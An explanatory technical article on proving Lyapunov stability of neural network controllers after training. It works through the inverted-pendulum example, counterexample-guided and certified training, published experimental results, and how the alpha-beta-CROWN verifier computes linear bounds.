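# Verifying neural controllers after training: what a complete verifier proves about stability and what it leaves unproved

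## Controllers, closed loops and Lyapunov stability

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for its motors, valves or thrusters. In a neural controller, the rule is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights until the system behaves well in simulation. Good behaviour in simulation is weak evidence where a failure would have serious consequences. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) names autonomous driving, robotics and power systems as fields that need formal proof in addition to simulation.

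Post-training verification is one way to get such a proof. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, a complete verifier (a program designed to determine whether a condition holds at every point of a region) checks an inequality that implies stability. The inequality comes from the theory of stability that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892.

### A pendulum with a limited motor

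The usual test case is the inverted pendulum, a rod with a weight at one end and a motor at the pivot that must bring the rod upright and keep it there. One reason to study such a simple machine, given in Tedrake's MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics* (2024), is that most robot arms with several links move like a collection of coupled pendulums.

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and represent it by a mathematical model of its dynamics. The pendulum's state x consists of two numbers, the angle θ from the upright position and the angular velocity ω. The motor's torque is u. With mass m, length l and friction b, the model in continuous time is

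rate of change of θ = ω

rate of change of ω = (9.81 m l sin θ − b ω + u) / (m l²).

*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) sets m = 0.15, l = 0.5 and b = 0.1, and later work has kept these values. With these values, the torque from gravity is greatest when the rod is horizontal, at about 0.74 newton-metres.

A learned controller needs time to compute each command, so Wu and colleagues argue that control is in effect a sequence of discrete steps. They advance the model by 0.05 seconds at a time, as do Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. With the constants filled in, one step reads

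next θ = θ + 0.05 ω

next ω = ω + 0.05 (19.62 sin θ − 2.67 ω + 26.67 u).

The difficulty of the task depends mostly on the limit on u. Wu and colleagues allow 6 newton-metres, about 8.15 times the greatest torque gravity exerts on the rod, so the motor can overcome gravity at any angle. When they ran an older training method with no limit, it produced a provably stable controller in every run, but even this generous limit cut the success rate to 20% and raised the average running time from 28 to 519 seconds. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses much lower limits. One of its pendulums has a motor with 1.02 times gravity's greatest torque, which can only just lift the rod from the horizontal. Another, whose controller receives the angle but not the velocity, has a motor with one third of gravity's greatest torque. That motor can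 hold the rod still only up to a tilt of 19.5 degrees, and beyond that a rod at rest falls whatever the controller does.

The limit has to appear in the controller's own formula, or the proof would concern a motor that nobody has. Yang and colleagues write the controller, π, as

π(x) = clamp( φ(x) − φ(x\*) + u\*, u_lo, u_up ).

Here φ is the neural network, x\* is the target state and u\* is the command that keeps the plant at the target (zero torque, for an upright pendulum). The clamp replaces anything below u_lo with u_lo and anything above u_up with u_up. Subtracting φ(x\*) guarantees that the command at the target is exactly u\*, whatever the trained weights are. The networks are tiny by current standards. The one for the pendulum with full measurements has four layers of eight neurons.

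Putting u = π(x) into the model removes the free input. What remains is the closed loop, the plant and its controller taken together as one system that evolves by itself. In discrete time it is a single function g, with

next state = g(x),

and in continuous time it is a function f, with

rate of change of x = f(x).

All the questions about the controller are now questions about g or f. Since g contains a neural network, a sine and a clamp, it is impractical to analyse by hand.

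### What it means for the closed loop to be stable

An equilibrium is a state x\* at which the closed loop stays once it is there, meaning g(x\*) = x\* in discrete time or f(x\*) = 0 in continuous time. The upright pendulum at rest is an equilibrium because of the subtraction in the controller's formula.

Staying at the target once there is a weak property, since a pencil balanced on its point has it too. Asymptotic stability is more useful. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) defines it in two parts. The equilibrium x\* is stable if for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that any trajectory starting within δ of x\* stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all trajectories that start close enough converge to x\*. Convergence alone is not enough, because a pendulum that made a full turn after the slightest nudge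 and then settled would meet the second condition but not the first.

Asymptotic stability guarantees convergence only from *some* neighbourhood of the target, which might be very small. An engineer wants to know how far the pendulum can lean, and how fast it can be moving, before the controller can no longer recover it. The region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium, describes these limits. It depends on both the plant and the controller. For the motor with one third of gravity's pull, a rod at rest 30 degrees from upright lies outside the region unless the controller can let the rod fall and swing it up again from below.

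Safety is a different property from stability. A system is safe if it never enters a set of bad states, and engineers certify this with other tools, such as the barrier functions that Li and colleagues also treat. Neither property implies the other, since a stable drone may hit a wall on its way to the target and a safe one may circle forever without reaching it. The discussion from here on covers only stability.

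### Lyapunov functions

Lyapunov's method is a way to prove convergence without solving the equations of motion. The method is to find a single number, computed from the state, that decreases at every step and can reach its minimum only at the target. Solving the equations would be more direct, but MIT's *Underactuated Robotics* points out that even the plain pendulum has, in practice, no closed-form solution for the angle as a function of the starting state.

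Distance from the target, the obvious measure to try, fails because it can increase even when the controller is acting correctly. Wu and colleagues start their training from a classical linear controller, u = −1.977 θ − 0.976 ω. If the pendulum is at rest at θ = 0.1 radians, this controller applies a torque of about −0.2 newton-metres, which is within even the tightest of the limits above. After one step the velocity is −0.166, but the angle is still 0.1 because the initial velocity was zero. The rod is now moving back towards the top, as it should, yet the squared distance θ² + ω² has risen from 0.010 to 0.037.

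A measure that weighs angle and velocity together does better. Take

V(x) = (θ + 0.04 ω)² + (θ + 0.8 ω)².

On the same step, V drops from 0.020 to 0.010. For small tilts, a calculation with the linearised pendulum shows that V drops by at least 11% at every step, from any direction.

A Lyapunov function is a function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory in a region. People often describe V as a kind of energy, and the mechanical energy of a pendulum with friction almost meets this definition when the equilibrium is the hanging position. It does not work for the upright position, where potential energy is at its highest. In the work discussed here, training produces V along with the controller, and V is only a Lyapunov candidate until someone proves that it decreases as required.

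The other two requirements come free if V has the right form. Yang and colleagues use either a quadratic function, like the one above, or

V(x) = |φ_V(x) − φ_V(x\*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x\*)‖₁,

where φ_V is a second neural network, R is a matrix of trainable numbers, I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive constant, and the double bars add up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Both terms vanish at x\*. The first is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere else because the matrix εI + RᵀR sends no nonzero vector to zero. So V is a valid candidate for any weights at all, and only the decrease remains to be checked.

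### Why the decrease forces convergence

The version of the decrease condition that these papers verify in discrete time is

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) for every x in S,

where κ (kappa) is a constant between 0 and 1 and S is an invariant set around the equilibrium, meaning that g(x) lies in S whenever x does. Assume that S is bounded and that V is continuous, and positive on S and its boundary except at x\*. The proof is short.

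Start anywhere in S and call the successive states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Invariance keeps all of them in S, so the inequality applies at each step, and chaining it t times gives

V(xₜ) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ V(x₀).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so V(xₜ) does too. For any ball around x\*, however small, V has a positive minimum on the part of S and its boundary outside the ball. Once V(xₜ) falls below this minimum, the state must be inside the ball, and it stays there because V never rises. This holds for every such ball, so the states converge to x\*. The same argument gives the other half of asymptotic stability, because a trajectory that starts close enough to x\* has V below the minimum from the start, so it never leaves the ball.

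The constant κ sets the guaranteed rate of convergence, with V shrinking by at least a fraction κ at each step. With κ = 0.1, V is guaranteed to be below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps, or 2.2 seconds for the pendulum. With κ = 0.001, the same guarantee takes 4,603 steps, or nearly four minutes. The actual system may converge much faster, since κ is a lower bound that must hold everywhere in S. A larger κ gives a stronger guarantee but is harder to verify.

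Convergence does not strictly require κ. Bof and colleagues prove it from V(g(x)) < V(x) away from the equilibrium, but they must also show that V cannot level off at a value c above zero. They argue that if it did, the trajectory would stay in a closed, bounded shell of states around x\*. The one-step drop in V has a positive minimum on that shell, so V would eventually fall below c, which is a contradiction.

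In continuous time, the slope of V along the motion, which is the gradient of V multiplied by f(x), must be at most −κV(x). V then decays at least as fast as e^(−κt), where κ is now a rate per second. This condition requires V to have a gradient, but the neural form above does not have one everywhere because it contains absolute values.

### Sublevel sets as invariant sets

The proof relied on an invariant set, and it is easy to pick a set that is not invariant. Yang and colleagues study the pendulum on the box where θ and ω both lie between −12 and 12. At the corner θ = 12, ω = 12, the next angle is 12 + 0.05 × 12 = 12.6, which is outside the box. No torque can prevent this, because torque affects only the velocity during that step.

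The Lyapunov function itself supplies a better set. Choose a threshold ρ (rho) and take the sublevel set, the states where V(x) < ρ. If the decrease condition holds throughout this set, then for any x in it

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) < ρ,

so the next state is in the set as well. Invariance costs no extra work: the inequality that drives the state towards the target also keeps it in. (When the check covers only a box of states, there is the further condition that no step from the set may leave the box.) Every state in the sublevel set therefore converges, which makes it a certified region, a set of starting states from which convergence has been proved and a subset of the region of attraction. Raising ρ enlarges the claim, and also the set of states at which the inequality has to hold.

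### Why simulation cannot settle the question

Lyapunov's method turns a statement about infinitely long trajectories into a statement about a single step. Shi and colleagues stress that anyone who checks the condition at all states in the region therefore doesn't need to reason about several steps in a row. A simulation stops after finitely many steps, so it can't establish what the pendulum would do afterwards.

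The inequality must still hold at every state, and the states form a continuum. Suppose someone tests it at a million random points in the pendulum's box and finds no violation. Standard statistics then gives 95% confidence that violations fill less than about three millionths of the box. That still leaves room for a patch of violations about 0.04 radians wide and 0.04 radians per second high. More samples would reduce the size of the patch that could go undetected, but no finite number could rule one out.

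The set of states that fail to converge can have zero area. Suppose the motor's maximum torque is one third of gravity's maximum torque on the pendulum, and the controller pushes at full torque towards the top when the rod is at rest 19.5 degrees from upright. The motor and gravity cancel exactly at that angle, so the rod stays there. The states from which the rod approaches this balance point form a curve in the plane of angle and velocity. If the controller recovers the pendulum from both sides of the curve, simulations from random starting states will succeed with probability one, even though the claim that every state converges is false. The Lyapunov condition fails at the balance point, because g(x) = x there and V does not decrease, but only a check that covers every state is sure to include that point.

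According to Wu and colleagues, earlier attempts to train on a fixed set of random states failed to produce Lyapunov functions that a verifier could confirm. Li and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the fact that a proof requires the Lyapunov conditions to hold at every state in the region, while some test-set errors are acceptable in ordinary machine learning.

Counterexample search, usually by projected gradient descent, takes less computation than random sampling and is more directed. The search keeps the weights fixed and changes the state. It starts from a batch of random states in the box and computes the violation V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) for each, along with its gradient with respect to x. It then moves each state a little in the direction that increases the violation, clips any coordinate that has left the box back to the edge, and repeats. Shi and colleagues take ten such steps.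 If the violation at a final state inside the sublevel set is positive, the condition is false, and one evaluation of the formula confirms it. If none is positive, the result is inconclusive, because the search climbs to the nearest peak and, as Shi and colleagues note, is not guaranteed to find the highest one. Proving the condition requires a bound on the violation that holds for all the states in a region at once.

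## Verifying after training compared with verifying during training

A bound that covers every state in a region takes far more computation than a gradient-based search for one bad state, so designers have to decide when to compute it. In post-training verification, the designer finishes training without the verifier, freezes the weights, and then runs the verifier to check the decrease condition over the region of interest, a box of states B.

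After training, every input to the check is fixed: the plant model, the weights of the controller π and of the Lyapunov candidate V, the rate κ, the box B and the threshold ρ. The verifier proves the condition for all states in B with V(x) < ρ, returns a state that violates it, or runs out of time.

Verification after training is distinctive because nothing the verifier computed has influenced the controller's weights. Fixed weights alone don't distinguish it, since any proof of stability applies to one particular set of weights. Other approaches let the verifier's results influence the weights, try to do without a final check, or start from a controller that someone else has trained.

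### Other places to put the proof

The older arrangement puts an exact solver inside the training loop. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) alternates between a learner, which adjusts the weights by gradient descent on a sample of states, and a falsifier. The falsifier is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula, here one about real numbers, has a solution. The formula is the negation of the Lyapunov conditions, so a solution is a state, outside a tiny ball around the target, at which V is not positive or does not decrease. If the solver finds such a state, it is added to the training sample and the learner runs again. If the solver establishes that there is none, training stops and the proof is already complete. The solver sometimes returns a state that only nearly violates the conditions, but this only adds an unnecessary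 training point.

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, solve a mixed-integer program at every training iteration. The program describes each neuron with linear inequalities and a yes-or-no variable for whether the neuron is active, and its solver finds the state in the whole box that most violates the Lyapunov conditions. On their larger boxes, training took up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) confined to a vertical plane. Training took three days for a quadrotor free to move in three dimensions.

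Exact solvers are still used. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, fit the plant model to recorded data and then rely on an SMT solver for the certificate.

Certified training, the approach of Shi and colleagues, links training and verification more closely. Its training loss is the verifier's bound on the violation, rather than the violation at single points. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues lists certified training and counterexample-guided training as separate ways to produce a controller that a verifier can handle.

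For a learned model of a plant, a designer can also choose a structure that makes the decrease automatic, so it needs no checking. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) cites a 2019 method by Kolter and Manek that projects the model's predicted motion onto the half-space of motions allowed by a Lyapunov function. Wu and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers the learned model, not the true system. A controller has less freedom than a model because it cannot edit the motion directly. In the work discussed here, the construction therefore guarantees the easier conditions, such as V being positive away from the target, and a verifier has to check the decrease.

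Sometimes the controller is already given and only V has to be found. Chang and colleagues describe earlier work by Richards and others as learning the region of attraction of a given controller, with checks by sampling. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) includes training a certificate for a fixed controller among the methods it compares with joint training. A failure in this setting is hard to interpret, because the controller may be unstable, or it may be stable while no function of the chosen form proves it. Joint training can avoid the second problem because gradient descent can change the controller to suit V.

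### The argument for separation

Yang and colleagues argued in 2024 for leaving the verifier out of training, because the convergence proof for a sublevel set depends only on g, V, κ and ρ, not on the method used to find them. Training can therefore use whatever works, including random sampling, simulated trajectories, reinforcement learning and loss functions with no theory behind them. A poor heuristic can produce a controller that fails verification, but it doesn't affect the soundness of the proof when verification succeeds.

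Verifying after training also assumes that counterexamples found with little computation are good enough to guide training. Chang and colleagues posed the design problem as choosing weights that minimise the worst violation over all states. They used an exact solver because they reasoned that the worst violation had to be guaranteed, not just estimated. But the guarantee matters only for the weights that the designer finally uses. During training, the worst state serves only as a training point for weights that are about to change, so a nearly worst state found by gradient ascent should work about as well.

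If that is right, the computationally demanding check can run after training, in the best case only once. It requires only the finished weights and the plant model, so anyone can repeat it with a different or better verifier without retraining.

Apart from the point of logic, these are empirical claims, and they hold up to different degrees.

### How Yang and colleagues train

Their procedure is an instance of counterexample-guided training, which alternates between finding states that violate the condition and adjusting the weights to remove the violations. The condition they want to hold is that every state x in B satisfies one of two alternatives:

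- V(x) ≥ ρ, so that x lies outside the claimed region, or
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), and g(x) lies in B.

To turn this into a quantity that gradient descent can reduce, they start from the violation that a counterexample search climbs,

F(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ) V(x),

and add H(x), the total amount by which the coordinates of the next state g(x) stick out of the box. The combined violation at x is

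L(x) = max( 0, min( max(0, F(x)) + c₀ H(x), ρ − V(x) ) ),

where c₀ is a positive constant. Suppose κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1. A state with V = 0.5 whose successor has V = 0.47 needed to reach 0.45, so F = 0.02, and the violation is 0.02 if the successor is still in the box. A state with V = 1.2 has ρ − V = −0.2, so its violation is zero wherever the plant goes next. Training thus puts no effort into states outside the region that the proof will claim.

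Each iteration has four steps.

1. Sample points on the surface of B and move them along the surface in the direction that lowers V. Multiply the lowest value found by a factor γ greater than 1 to get ρ. The factor lets the sublevel set grow until the sides of the box cut it off.
2. Sample states inside B and move them by projected gradient ascent in the direction that raises L.
3. Add the resulting states to a training set that also keeps those from earlier iterations.
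4. Run gradient descent on the weights for several passes over the training set, then return to the first step with the new weights.

Yang and colleagues begin with a small box and enlarge it gradually, which makes the early iterations easier.

The loss in the fourth step contains more than the violations:

total loss = Σ L(x) + c₁ Σ max( 0, V(y)/ρ − 1 ) + c₂ ‖weights‖₁ + c₃ (observer error).

The first sum runs over the training set. A controller with a uselessly small sublevel set could minimise this sum, and the set's volume has no closed formula to maximise instead. The second sum therefore encourages a larger set. It runs over candidate states y that the designer would like the set to include, and each state contributes until V(y) falls below ρ.

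If the candidate states are all on one side, the region grows lopsidedly, and if they are scattered irregularly, they pull the region in conflicting directions and make the decrease harder to achieve. Yang and colleagues start with states on a single level curve of the Lyapunov function for the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the classical linear controller for the plant linearised at the target. Once the region is reasonably large, they can pick states slightly outside it.

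The third term adds up the absolute values of the weights. Small weights limit how steeply the networks can vary, so this term makes them easier to verify later, although training never calls the verifier.

The last term applies when the controller cannot measure the whole state, as with the pendulum whose controller receives only the angle. Another network, the observer, then estimates the full state, and the term penalises errors in its prediction of the next state. Yang and colleagues found that training easily diverged without this term.

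### Whether cheap counterexamples are enough

Yang and colleagues used this procedure to train and then formally verify controllers for five tasks, without an exact solver during training. The hardest task was controlling a planar quadrotor that senses its surroundings through six lidar rays, a system with eight variables when the observer's errors are included.

Wu and colleagues provide a more direct test. In their method, which lies between the two arrangements, gradient search supplies counterexamples within each round of training and a mixed-integer verifier runs at the end of the round. They also ran a version in which the mixed-integer solver supplied all the counterexamples. On the pendulum, this raised the average time from about 8 seconds to more than 300 and lowered the success rate from 100% to 80%. On path tracking, where a vehicle has to follow a circle, it took more than 550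 seconds and succeeded in 10% of runs, while the usual method took 10 to 14 seconds and succeeded in 100%. The exact counterexamples did not produce better controllers, probably because the solver used up time that could have gone into updating the weights, as the pendulum runs had a limit of ten minutes.

Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues report a similar gain in *Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic*, but they start from a method that calls a mixed-integer solver at every iteration. They add a faster stage before it, which trains the controller and V on simulated trajectories of at most 15 steps and scores them on how far V falls and how well the controller does its task. The average training time dropped from 33 minutes 56 seconds to 1 minute 48 seconds for the pendulum, and from about four minutes to 15 seconds for a path-following unicycle.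 They write that this "decouples efficient learning from certificate enforcement", but the decoupling is partial because the solver still repairs the weights whenever it finds a violation.

An older result by Dai and colleagues helps explain why many rough counterexamples can be more useful than a few exact ones. They tested two ways of using their solver's output. One added the states it found to a growing training set, and the other directly reduced the single worst violation by following its gradient with respect to the weights. On a small box for the pendulum, the training-set method took 8.4 seconds and the direct method took 224. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, the training-set method had produced nothing after five days, while the direct method finished in 65.7 hours on average. Dai and colleagues suspect overfitting in the training-set method. A limited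 number of states can represent a plane but not a 12-dimensional space, so each repair caused new violations elsewhere. Gradient search eases this problem because a graphics processor can run it from many starting points at once.

Later work largely agrees. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses projected gradient descent instead of what it calls "expensive verifiers", and *PolarNet* (2026), in its survey of related methods, says that gradient search makes training more efficient.

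One limit of the premise is that counterexamples help much less when the controller doesn't already nearly work. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried counterexample-guided training with no preparatory stage on a planar quadrotor and on a cart-pole, a cart that must balance a pole hinged to its top. No run produced a controller that passed even a simulation test. Violations accumulated faster than training could remove them. Earlier methods avoided this by starting from an LQR controller or one trained by reinforcement learning, but Li and colleagues object that such starting points need careful tuning for each new plant.

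The controller must also be able to meet the condition. Earlier formulations required V to decrease throughout the box, including at states outside the claimed region. When Yang and colleagues trained the planar quadrotor that way, gradient search never stopped finding counterexamples. The search takes little compute, and besides guiding training, it showed before anyone had run the verifier that a proof was impossible. When the condition was restricted to the sublevel set, the same search eventually found no more counterexamples.

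High dimension is another obstacle. On a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, Li and colleagues often found new counterexamples after long refinement just by running the gradient search longer and from more starting points.

If a verifier's bounds are too loose, proving a condition may take years even when the condition has no violations. Gradient search cannot detect this problem because it measures the violation, not the verifier's bound on it. Certified training is meant to bring the bound closer to the actual violation.

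### Whether the expensive check runs only once

Yang and colleagues write that the computationally demanding verification "only needs to run once post-training", which is true when the check succeeds. If it fails, the designer has to train again and will naturally want to use the violating state that the verifier returned. The procedure then becomes that of Wu and colleagues, in which the verifier runs at the end of each round and its counterexamples are added to the next round's training set.

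Ledesma Martin and Pauli counted how many rounds of training and verification it takes. They first trained the controller to imitate an LQR controller, then trained V for that controller, and then trained both together, using gradient search to find counterexamples. After 500 passes of joint training, a mixed-integer verifier checked the result. If it found violations, they added these to the training data permanently and trained for another 500 passes. They ran this on the pendulum and on path tracking with six forms of V, five times each, with a 15-minute limit per run.

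| Form of the Lyapunov candidate V | Mean rounds, pendulum | Mean rounds, path tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic function | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PLNet, a network that stays between two quadratic bowls | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Convex network plus a squared-distance term | 5.25 | 4.2 |
| Convex network plus a sum of absolute values | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary network | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary network, made positive, plus a sum of absolute values | 9.4 | 7.2 |

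For the quadratic function and the PLNet on the pendulum, every run passed at the first attempt, so the claim of a single check was true. For the form in the last row, the verifier ran more than nine times on average, with about 4,700 passes of joint training in between. These averages cover only successful runs, so the average of 5.25 for the convex network with the squared-distance term on the pendulum excludes one run that produced no proof within the time limit.

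The table covers only five runs per form, and the number of rounds varied widely. For the convex network with absolute values on the pendulum, the standard deviation was as large as the mean. The ordinary network needed fewer rounds than its positive version on both plants, even though a V that is positive by construction leaves the verifier one less condition to check. Having fewer conditions to check therefore does not explain the differences between forms. Shape is a more plausible factor, because the two forms that did best stay close to a plain bowl, but Ledesma Martin and Pauli did not isolate its effect. In a separate set of single runs, narrower limits on the PLNet raised the pendulum's count from one round to three but gave the largest certified region of the series.

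Checking also continues after a threshold passes, because the designer wants the largest ρ that does. Yang and colleagues search for it by bisection, running the verifier again at each trial value. Narrowing the range of uncertainty to 1% of its initial width takes seven halvings. Other methods need fewer verifier runs. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* runs a gradient search at each trial threshold and calls the verifier only if the search finds no counterexample. Li and colleagues adjust the thresholds within a single run of the verifier.

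So the claim holds in a weaker form. The slow check runs perhaps ten or twenty times instead of at every training iteration, which still saves a lot of time. A single formal check of the cart-pole took Li and colleagues about 21 hours, far too long to repeat at every iteration.

### Changing the verifier without retraining

Yang and colleagues took networks trained with the code of Wu and colleagues and, without changing the weights, verified them again with alpha-beta-CROWN instead of the mixed-integer solver. They certified a larger region for both the pendulum and path tracking, because their version of the condition does not require the Lyapunov function to decrease outside that region.

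Through this exercise, Yang and colleagues also found an error in the original verification code for one of the plants, a planar vertical-takeoff aircraft with six state variables. The check was meant to cover the box in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, except for a small cube around the target where all six coordinates are below 0.1 in absolute value. The code confused a maximum with a minimum, so it left out every state in which *any* coordinate was below 0.1 in absolute value. This excluded about 47% of the box instead of the intended millionth. Wu and colleagues corrected the code in December 2023, but Yang and colleagues report that the corrected version could not finish training on that plant.

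However, this benefit does not depend on separating verification from training. The networks in question were trained with a verifier in the loop, and an outsider could still check them with another tool. A proof concerns only the final weights, so anyone who has the weights and the plant model can attempt one, however the network was trained. The narrower benefit of separation is that no particular verifier's counterexamples or bounds have shaped the weights, so a designer can change verifiers without rewriting training code.

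Because the weights are frozen, a designer can also extend a proof to a larger region after training. Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained their pendulum controllers on the box from −12 to 12, then verified successive rings around it until one failed. With the PLNet, the certified area grew from 132 to 821 on average, which took about two minutes of extra verification and no further training.

### Simulation and proof on the cart-pole

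If verification comes after training, designers need some sign during training that a controller is ready to be verified. An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that simulation, the obvious choice, can be a poor sign.

Their method has two stages. The first trains V to approximate a function that stays below 1 exactly where trajectories converge. It draws training states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and widens the training box to include the states that converging trajectories visit. The second stage is counterexample-guided refinement. To see what each part contributes, they removed parts of the method and tested the resulting controllers in three ways: simulating trajectories from random states in the claimed region, running a strong gradient search for violations, and attempting formal verification. For the cart-pole, the percentages of runs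 that passed were as follows.

| Training | Simulated trajectories | Gradient search | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Refinement only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, with random sampling in the first | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After the first stage alone, every run passed in simulation, but none could be formally verified. The planar quadrotor runs likewise passed in simulation but failed under gradient search, although even the complete method could not produce a full formal proof for that system.

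Gradient search had already found states where V does not decrease, so a faster verifier or tighter bounds would not have made the proofs succeed. Trajectories from those states may still converge, because V can rise briefly along a converging trajectory, as the squared distance did for the pendulum released at 0.1 radians. The simulations of the controllers may therefore have been accurate.

The simulations tested whether trajectories converge from sampled starting states, not whether V decreases at every state. They used V only to choose the starting states. The score was 100% both before and after refinement, so it did not reflect the change that made a proof possible. A designer who used simulation to decide when to stop training would have stopped too early in every run.

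Simulation still provides statistical evidence about convergence. For the 12-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues simulated over a million trajectories from the claimed region, and all of them converged. As with random sampling of the pendulum's box, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three starting states in a million fail, provided that they are drawn in the same way. That would be reassuring for many purposes, but it does not contribute to a proof. Where the longer gradient search still finds violations inside the claimed region, the condition is false, and no verifier could prove it for those weights and that threshold.

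## What a complete verifier does

No verifier can prove a false condition, and whether a true one gets proved depends on the verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every condition it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true condition true. Soundness here refers to exact real arithmetic and ignores the rounding errors of the computer that runs the controller.

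A verifier can easily be sound or complete without being both. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but incomplete. A gradient search that answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, as Szász and colleagues observe, because a true condition has no counterexamples. But it is unsound, because it also answers "true" when it misses a counterexample to a false condition. Soundness matters more for stability, since an unsound verifier may certify a bad controller, while an incomplete one may fail to certify a good one.

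### Verified, falsified or unknown

A run of alpha-beta-CROWN ends with one of three answers.

- "Verified" means that the bounds prove the condition at every state in the box.
- "Falsified" means that the verifier found a state that violates the condition.
- "Unknown" means that the run ended without a proof or a counterexample.

When a verifier returns "unknown", the condition may still hold. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues gives 360 seconds as the software's default time limit for refining bounds. The cart-pole proof described earlier took about 21 hours, so stopping after six minutes would have given "unknown" for a true condition.

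The verifier normally works in three stages, starting with the one that needs the least computation. It first runs a gradient search for counterexamples. If that finds none, it computes a single bound over the whole box; the tutorial calls this stage the incomplete verifier. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box into smaller ones and bounds each of them (branch-and-bound). The tutorial calls this last stage the complete verifier, but it too returns an inconclusive result if it reaches its time limit. "Complete" therefore describes what the algorithm would do with unlimited time, and even that needs qualification when the plant contains functions such as sine.

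### From a formula to a linear bound

The condition to prove is that the violation

F(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ) V(x)

is never positive in the box. The verifier therefore needs an upper bound on F. Papers on verification usually reverse the sign and look for a lower bound on a function that must stay positive, which is the same calculation.

The verifier first represents F as a computation graph, in which each node performs an elementary operation and passes the result to the nodes that use it. For the pendulum, the graph takes the state as input and applies the layers of the controller, then the sine, products and sums of the plant model. It evaluates V at the old and new states, and a final node takes the difference. The verifier handles the plant model in the same way as the neural networks. In continuous time, F contains the gradient of V, so the verifier adds nodes that compute the gradient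 by the chain rule and bounds them too.

The simplest way to bound a graph is interval bound propagation, which pushes a range of values forward through each node. It is fast, but it does not account for how quantities depend on each other. For example, take y = x − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, where ReLU(z), the usual activation function in these networks, is the larger of z and 0. The first term lies between −1 and 1 and the second between 0 and 1, so the computed interval for y is −2 to 1. The true range is −1 to 0, since y = −2 would require x to be −1 in the first term and 1 in the second, and y can be positive only if the two terms use different values of x.

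Linear bound propagation keeps track of these connections by using lines in place of fixed numbers. It encloses each nonlinear operation between a lower and an upper line that are valid over the range of the operation's input, a step known as linear relaxation. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between ℓ and u. If ℓ is at least 0, the output equals z, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If ℓ is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and the bounds are

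α z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u (z − ℓ) / (u − ℓ), for any α between 0 and 1.

In the example, ℓ = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) lies between αx and 0.5x + 0.5. Subtracting from x gives

0.5x − 0.5 ≤ y ≤ (1 − α) x.

The left side is never below −1, the exact minimum. With α = 1 the right side is 0, the exact maximum, but with α = 0 it reaches 1, which is no better than the interval bound. The software can therefore tune these slopes, the "alpha" in its name, by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. The "beta" refers to extra multipliers that it optimises when it splits on the sign of a neuron's input.

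Other operations have their own lines. Between 0 and π the sine curve bends downwards, so the straight line joining two points of the curve lies below it and a tangent lies above it. Between −π and 0 the roles are reversed, and when the range includes both positive and negative angles, both bounds are tangents. For a product xy, with x between ℓx and ux and y between ℓy and uy, one valid pair is

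ℓy x + ℓx y − ℓx ℓy ≤ xy ≤ ℓy x + ux y − ux ℓy.

If both variables range from 1 to 2, their product at the centre is 2.25, and these bounds are 2 and 2.5 there. Similar linear bounds exist for division, exponentials, logarithms, hyperbolic tangents and many other functions.

The verifier combines the lines by working backwards from the output. It starts with F and replaces each node by its bound in terms of the nodes that feed it. For an upper bound on F, a ReLU with a positive coefficient gets its upper line, and a ReLU with a negative coefficient gets its lower line. Linear layers need no approximation, so the verifier simply multiplies by their weights. Once it reaches the state, it has numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

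F(x) ≤ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b for every x in the box.

Finding the largest value of the right-hand side needs no search. With coordinate i between ℓᵢ and uᵢ, the maximum puts each coordinate at its upper end if its coefficient is positive and at its lower end if it is negative:

maximum = Σ max(aᵢ, 0) uᵢ + Σ min(aᵢ, 0) ℓᵢ + b.

If this number is zero or less, the condition holds throughout the box. The tutorial uses the reverse convention, so there the minimum of a lower bound over the box must be positive. The method is sound because every replacement can only raise the bound on F.

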